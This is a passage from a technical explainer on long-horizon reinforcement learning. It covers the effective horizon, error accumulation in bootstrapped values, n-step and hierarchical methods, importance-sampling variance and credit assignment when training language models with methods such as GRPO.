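The number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A tiny network with 100 weights and ten possible settings for each has 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, whose natural logarithm is about 230. But the first step requires finding the most optimistic of all remaining candidates, and Du and colleagues note that the algorithm is not computationally efficient. Researchers have since found faster algorithms for some special cases, including linear MDPs.

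Under a standard assumption, no algorithm can close this gap in general. In 2022 Daniel Kane and co-workers studied problems with deterministic transitions, random rewards, a constant number of actions and optimal values that are linear in known features. A learner needs only polynomially many samples to solve these problems, but the team proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve all of them unless NP = RP. This equality would mean fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP, which theorists consider very unlikely.

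Rawat and Rust warn that finding good weights for a neural network may suffer from the curse of dimensionality even when a few parameters are enough to represent the values. The error to minimise can have many local minima, and randomising the search does not remove the difficulty in the worst case. A small training error can also occur even when the values are far off. If γ = 0.99 and every value is too high by 50, the Bellman error is only 0.5, although this particular mistake changes no decision.

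### Predicting when deep reinforcement learning works

Worst cases are a poor guide to which problems a standard algorithm will solve. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested this on 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the game collection Procgen and 33 MiniGrid mazes. They shortened the episodes to between 10 and 200 steps and listed every state, up to tens of millions per environment. They could then calculate theoretical bounds exactly and compare them with how many samples PPO and DQN needed to find an optimal policy.

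In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q-value under a policy that acts at random. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

Laidlaw and colleagues built a simple algorithm on this observation. At each step it tries every sequence of k actions, completes each sequence m times with random actions, and averages the total rewards. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence. With A actions and episodes of H steps, this takes H² · Aᵏ · m steps of experience, or H² · Aʰ, where

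h = k + log_A m

The *effective horizon* is the smallest h for which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. With three actions, one step of search and nine random runs per action, h = 1 + log₃ 9 = 3.

h can be small even when the reward comes after a long delay. Suppose every correct move earns a point, but the agent receives the points only at the end. Random runs still score higher on average after a correct move, so a few runs are enough to identify that move. In the tree with one rewarded leaf, nearly all random runs score zero, and h is about as large as H.

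For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, h is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with a worst-case bound of about 10²⁵. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. The table shows the rank correlation between each bound and the number of samples the algorithms needed in the environments they solved.

| Basis of the bound | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
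| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Lookahead needed if the agent ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Time for random actions to try every state-action pair | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Size of the state-action table | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Number of possible action sequences | 0.24 | 0.15 |

So the size of the table, which determines how much experience a careful tabular learner needs, poorly predicts how hard these environments are for deep networks. The effective horizon ranked the environments by difficulty for PPO and DQN about as well as each algorithm's results ranked them for the other, which gave a correlation of 0.77. But its bounds were typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

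Laidlaw and colleagues also tried to predict the effect of *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards without changing the best policy. Across 77 modified mazes, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The lookahead bound did worse for PPO (0.20) but better for DQN (0.70). Full-length Atari games have too many states to list, so they ran their simple algorithm directly on seven of these games. It beat both PPO and DQN in two games and only one of them in three others.

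In a deterministic environment, an agent can succeed by memorising a single sequence of actions. The effective horizon therefore helps explain why random exploration is often enough, but not why a network's values are useful in states it has never seen. Later in 2023, Laidlaw and colleagues extended the analysis to random environments with an algorithm that runs a few rounds of fitting Q-functions to randomly collected data. Its performance also correlated strongly with that of PPO and DQN. The theory assumes that the fitted function generalises well to new data from the same distribution, as neural networks usually do.

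## Long horizons with approximate values, up to 2026

Laidlaw and colleagues' environments lasted at most 200 steps, but a robot may need thousands of steps to finish a task. Over that many steps, a value network can fail even if it handles many state variables well, because bootstrapping errors accumulate across the steps between a state and a distant reward.

Suppose each target is too high by 0.1. With γ = 0.999, a common setting for long tasks, the errors add up to 0.1/(1−γ) = 100. A larger network may reduce the 0.1, but the errors still accumulate over just as many steps.

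### Skipping links

The *n-step returns* that made DQN diverge less often also shorten the chain. Their target contains n recorded rewards:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · maxₐ Q(sₜ₊ₙ, a)

If every target is still too high by 0.1, the total error is now 0.1/(1−γⁿ). With n = 50, this is about 2 instead of 100. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) gives the same factor for a related method and notes that the improvement can reach n-fold when γ is close to 1.

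The drawback is that the recorded rewards depend on the actions in the data, which may be bad. Suppose that in a recorded run, the grid world's agent starts two cells to the left of the goal, moves right, and then moves back left. The first move is worth 8.5, but the two-step target is −1 − 0.95 + 0.95² × 8.5 = 5.72, so the learner undervalues a good first move because of the bad second one. Longer returns also vary more from run to run. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) points out that, with fixed data, it becomes unclear which policy the learned values describe. A learned model of the environment could simulate the current policy instead, but methods that do this often have to keep their simulations short.

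### Weights that explode

In principle, a learner can use *importance sampling* to correct for the data's actions coming from a different policy. It multiplies the reward from each recorded run by the ratio of the run's probability under the policy of interest to its probability under the policy that produced the data. The environment's transition probabilities cancel, leaving a product with one ratio of action probabilities per step.

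In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named the curse after what happens to this product. In their example, states lie on a circle and the agent moves one place clockwise or counterclockwise. Suppose the data come from a policy that moves clockwise with probability 0.6, and the policy to be evaluated moves counterclockwise with probability 0.6. The ratio is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for a counterclockwise move and 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 for a clockwise move.

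The average ratio is 1, but the average squared ratio is 7/6, so over 100 steps the average squared weight is (7/6)¹⁰⁰, or about 5 million. A typical run has 40 counterclockwise moves and a weight of about 0.0003, while a few very rare runs have enormous weights and account for most of the average. If each run earns a reward of about 1, estimating the mean to within about 0.1 takes roughly 500 million runs.

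The remedy is to weight single steps instead of whole runs. Liu and colleagues multiply each reward by

w(s) · π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)

where π is the policy of interest, π₀ is the policy behind the data, and w(s) is how often π visits state s relative to π₀. On the circle, both policies visit every state equally often, so w is 1 everywhere and the weight is 1.5 or 0.67 however long the run lasts.

In most problems w is unknown, but it must satisfy a balance condition. For a task without discounting, w(s′) must equal the average of w(s) · π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) over the recorded transitions that lead to s′. The learner trains w to satisfy this condition and trains a second function to identify states where the condition fails. This removes the product, but the data must still include every state that π visits, and errors in w add a new source of error to the estimate. The method evaluates a given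 policy rather than finding a good one.

### A billion transitions

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data would overcome long horizons. They studied *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything new. Their four simulated robotics tasks were:

- moving eight cubes to given positions with a robot arm
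- solving a puzzle with 20 buttons, in which pressing one button also switches its neighbours
- solving the same type of puzzle with 24 buttons
- walking a humanoid robot through a giant maze.

For each task, the researchers generated datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. Scripts produced the data by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places. To rule out other difficulties, the researchers gave the agent the state as a short list of numbers instead of images, and removed some goals that might have required generalising beyond the data.

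None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, and all scored zero on the cubes. One of the methods, SAC+BC, is an actor-critic algorithm that penalises actions unlike those in the data. Its success rate on the 20-button puzzle was 17% with 1 million transitions, 19% with 10 million, 19% with 100 million and 16% with 1 billion. The 16% came entirely from one of the puzzle's five test goals, which SAC+BC reached 79% of the time.

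A larger network did not solve the problem either. The researchers trained SAC+BC with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times as many as before, which took eight days. This helped somewhat on some tasks, but performance often levelled off or fell, and the cube tasks remained unsolved. Transformers, more value networks, different learning rates and five times as much training did not help consistently. Replacing regression with classification and following the full derivative of the squared prediction error, two remedies from earlier research, did not help consistently either.

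The same methods generally did well on easier tasks with two cubes or 16 buttons, where the data came from the same scripts. This suggests that the data were good enough, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because the easier tasks also have fewer state variables.

### Locks with thousands of states

Park and colleagues used the combination lock, with H = 256 to 4,096 states, to isolate the effect of the horizon. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps left. The states have binary labels in random order, so states with similar labels need not have similar values. The longest lock has only 8,192 state-action pairs, which fit in a small table.

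The experiment compared ordinary DQN with a version that used 64-step returns. In the longest lock, the chain from start to finish has about 4,096 links for ordinary DQN and 64 for the 64-step version. If each link added an error of 0.01, the values at the start would be off by about 41 for ordinary DQN and 0.64 for the 64-step version. The right action in the first state is worth only 1 more than the wrong one, so even the smaller error could matter if it affected the two actions differently.

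The data covered all states and actions, so exploration was not an obstacle. Each segment for the 64-step learner contained either 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones, so the learner never had to deal with a good move followed by a bad one. The comparison therefore shows what shorter chains can achieve under favourable conditions.

As the lock became longer, the one-step learner's success rate fell faster than the other learner's. Both learners matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with the distance from the end. This difference was not visible in the training error alone. Larger networks, smaller learning rates and slower target networks gave little or no improvement.

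### Shorter chains and nearer goals

Long tasks can also be hard for the policy, even with perfect values. In the giant maze, the best next step towards a distant goal depends on the whole layout in between. In a *hierarchical* policy, a high-level policy picks a subgoal, such as a position 50 steps ahead, and a low-level policy picks the actions that lead there.

The table compares average success rates, in per cent, for methods that shorten the value chain, the policy's horizon or both. The maze figures are for 100 million transitions and the others are for 1 billion.

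| Task | One-step SAC+BC | n-step SAC+BC | Plain imitation | Hierarchical imitation | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 21 | 16 |
| 20 buttons | 16 | 71 | 0 | 5 | 96 | 98 |
| 24 buttons | 16 | 36 | 0 | 4 | 71 | 72 |
| Humanoid maze | 36 | 91 | 6 | 27 | 53 | 68 |

The n-step version of SAC+BC used the same network as the original and differed only in using 25-step returns for the puzzles and 50-step returns for the other tasks. It greatly improved the results on the puzzles and the maze but not on the cubes, where a hierarchical policy was necessary. The paper's own method, SHARSA, combines n-step returns with a hierarchical policy. A network trained to imitate the data proposes 32 subgoals, an n-step value function is used to pick the best one, and a second imitation network produces the actions to move towards it. Double SHARSA also uses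 values to choose the individual actions.

No method mastered all four tasks. The n-step methods assume that short segments of the data are close to optimal, although double SHARSA relaxes this somewhat. SHARSA's score on the cubes fell from 36% to 21% when the data grew from 100 million to 1 billion transitions. Park and colleagues also stress that two levels only reduce the accumulation of errors. With γ = 1, an n-step return divides the number of links by n, but that number still grows in proportion to the task's length.

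### Joining halves

Doubling the distance covered in each round would slow this growth. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, do this for tasks whose only aim is to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. If reaching g from s takes d steps, they define the value as V(s, g) = γᵈ. A route through an intermediate state w cannot be shorter than the best route, so the learner can use the update

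V(s, g) ← max over w of V(s, w) · V(w, g)

The method can use the values of one-step routes to compute those of two-step routes, then four-step, then eight-step. With the best choice of midpoints, it reaches routes of 4,096 steps after 12 doublings.

Fewer rounds do not guarantee a smaller error, because each join combines the errors of two estimates. If every join overstated the distance by 0.01, the estimate for a route of 4,096 steps, which contains 4,095 joins, would be about 41 too high, as in one-step learning. The accuracy of the short routes therefore matters, and the algorithm, TRL, gives them more weight in training.

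The maximum over midpoints is also a problem because it favours any state whose value is too high. TRL considers only midpoints that lie between s and g in the same recorded run, and replaces the hard maximum with a softer one. It performed much worse with random states as midpoints.

With the billion-transition datasets, TRL succeeded 97% of the time on the 20-button puzzle, compared with 19% for one-step learning and 47% for a method that used only the recorded distances. On the 24-button puzzle, the figures were 51%, 13% and 37%. In the maze, TRL and recorded distances both reached 79%, while one-step learning reached 3%. With n tuned separately for each task, n-step learning did about as well as TRL, so TRL's main advantage is that it needs no such tuning. TRL works only for goal-reaching tasks, and its values are biased if outcomes are random.

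### Evaluating several actions at once

*Action chunking* keeps the short chain of n-step returns, but its critic evaluates a state and the next h actions together (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*). In the grid world example, the target of 5.72 would then be the correct value of "right, then left" and would not lower the value of moving right.

They described these targets as unbiased. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) shows that this holds only if the recorded actions did not depend on what happened during the chunk. Suppose a ball rolls left or right at random, and the person controlling a robot watches it and then grabs on the correct side. In the data, "reach, then grab left" always succeeds, because the person did this only when the ball rolled left. The critic therefore gives the chunk a value of 1, but a robot that commits to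 it in advance succeeds only half the time.

Long chunks are also hard for a policy to learn and prevent it from reacting to new observations. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* therefore uses long chunks for the critic and shorter ones for the policy. A second critic estimates the value a short chunk can reach if the best remaining actions follow it. This method outperformed earlier ones on the six hardest environments in OGBench, the source of most of the robotics tasks above.

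Another approach checks the values against long runs. When outcomes are certain, an action is worth at least the rewards that followed it in any recorded run, plus the discounted value of the state that the run reached. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) adds a penalty when estimates violate such inequalities. In the grid world, 8.5 is above the bound of 5.72, so the run with the bad second move causes no penalty. The method improved on both one-step and n-step learning across several sets of tasks. But if outcomes are random, a lucky run can trigger the penalty even when the estimate is correct, which biases the values.

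The best number of steps may also vary within a task. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) trains the learner to choose both a future subgoal and how many steps to look ahead. This did better across 50 OGBench tasks than methods with a fixed number of steps.

### Distant goals say little about the next action

All these methods improve the values, but Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found a problem that arises even without a value function. An agent that learns to reach goals usually trains on recorded runs, with a later state in each run as the goal. The further away this state is, the less information it carries about the first action.

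Suppose a robot moves three cubes to new places in random order. If the goal is the state after the first move, it shows which cube the robot moved first, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information. If the goal is the final arrangement, it gives no information about which cube came first, because all six orders lead to it. Zhou and colleagues prove that this information never increases with distance to the goal when the data come from a policy that depends only on the current state.

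A policy trained on distant goals may therefore learn to ignore the goal. One experiment tested this with a perfect planner that gave each policy a series of nearby subgoals, so none had to reach a distant goal directly. Imitation policies trained on distant goals still did much worse than those trained on nearby ones. The gap was smaller for reinforcement learning policies, and its size depended on the training objective. The networks' actions had also become less sensitive to changes in the goal and more sensitive to changes in the state.

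Performance depends on more than how distant the goals are. Policies sometimes did well with distant goals if their training also included many nearby ones, but goals unrelated to the recorded run made every method perform worse.

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues trained a second policy on nearby goals only. They then trained the main policy to match both the second policy's actions and how those actions change with small changes in the state. Compared with matching the actions alone, this raised the success rate from 40% to 57% with two cubes and from 4% to 30% with three. With four cubes, the success rate was only 3%, and the extra training takes considerably more computation.

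### Language models without a critic

A language model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it finds out whether its answer is correct. Developers often avoid bootstrapping altogether by sampling complete answers and using their final rewards. A well-known example is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
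2. A program or another model scores each answer, for example with 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It makes all the tokens in answers with positive results more likely, and all the tokens in answers with negative results less likely.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO is based on PPO but uses the group average in place of a value network, which saves the memory and computation that a second large network would need.

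The rewards contain no estimates, so estimation errors cannot build up along the answer. However, every token gets the same credit. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training reinforces both the mistake and the correction. Such effects average out only over many samples.

Long tasks make this worse because successes become rare. A model that gets each of 500 necessary steps right with probability 0.99 succeeds 0.66% of the time. In about 95% of groups of eight attempts, every attempt fails, so all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing. Training on whole answers therefore requires a starting model that already succeeds fairly often, or easier tasks at first.

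Importance weights are needed again if developers reuse a batch of answers for several updates, because the text then comes from a slightly older policy. The weight for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each ratio typically differs from 1 by 5%, its average square is about 1.0025, and the average squared weight for an answer of 10,000 tokens is about 7 × 10¹⁰. PPO and GRPO avoid this product by using a separate ratio for each token and limiting its effect, which introduces some bias.

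### Bringing values back

An accurate value function could show which part of an answer determined whether it succeeded. In 2024, Amirhossein Kazemnejad and co-workers found that PPO's value networks were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps in mathematical reasoning. Their method, VinePPO, instead estimates the value of a point partway through an answer by generating several new continuations from it and averaging their rewards. It can restart from any point because the text so far is the whole state. The estimates are unbiased and improved the results, but nine continuations from each of 20 points would require 180 extra partial answers.

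A learned value network can also work if its training avoids bootstrapping. VAPO (ByteDance, 2025) first trains the network on the outcomes of a fixed policy, then continues training it on complete returns. It scored 60 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 50 for DAPO, which used the same base model but no value network.

In tasks with several turns, such as conversations, a developer can shorten the chain instead. ArCHer, from 2024, learns values for whole messages and uses them to train the policy that chooses the tokens. In a conversation of 20 messages with 200 tokens each, this shortens the chain from 4,000 links to 20.

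Some language model agents, such as those in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, still learned from whole-task rewards in 2026. But Tang and colleagues' note-taking system assigned credit more finely, without a learned value function.
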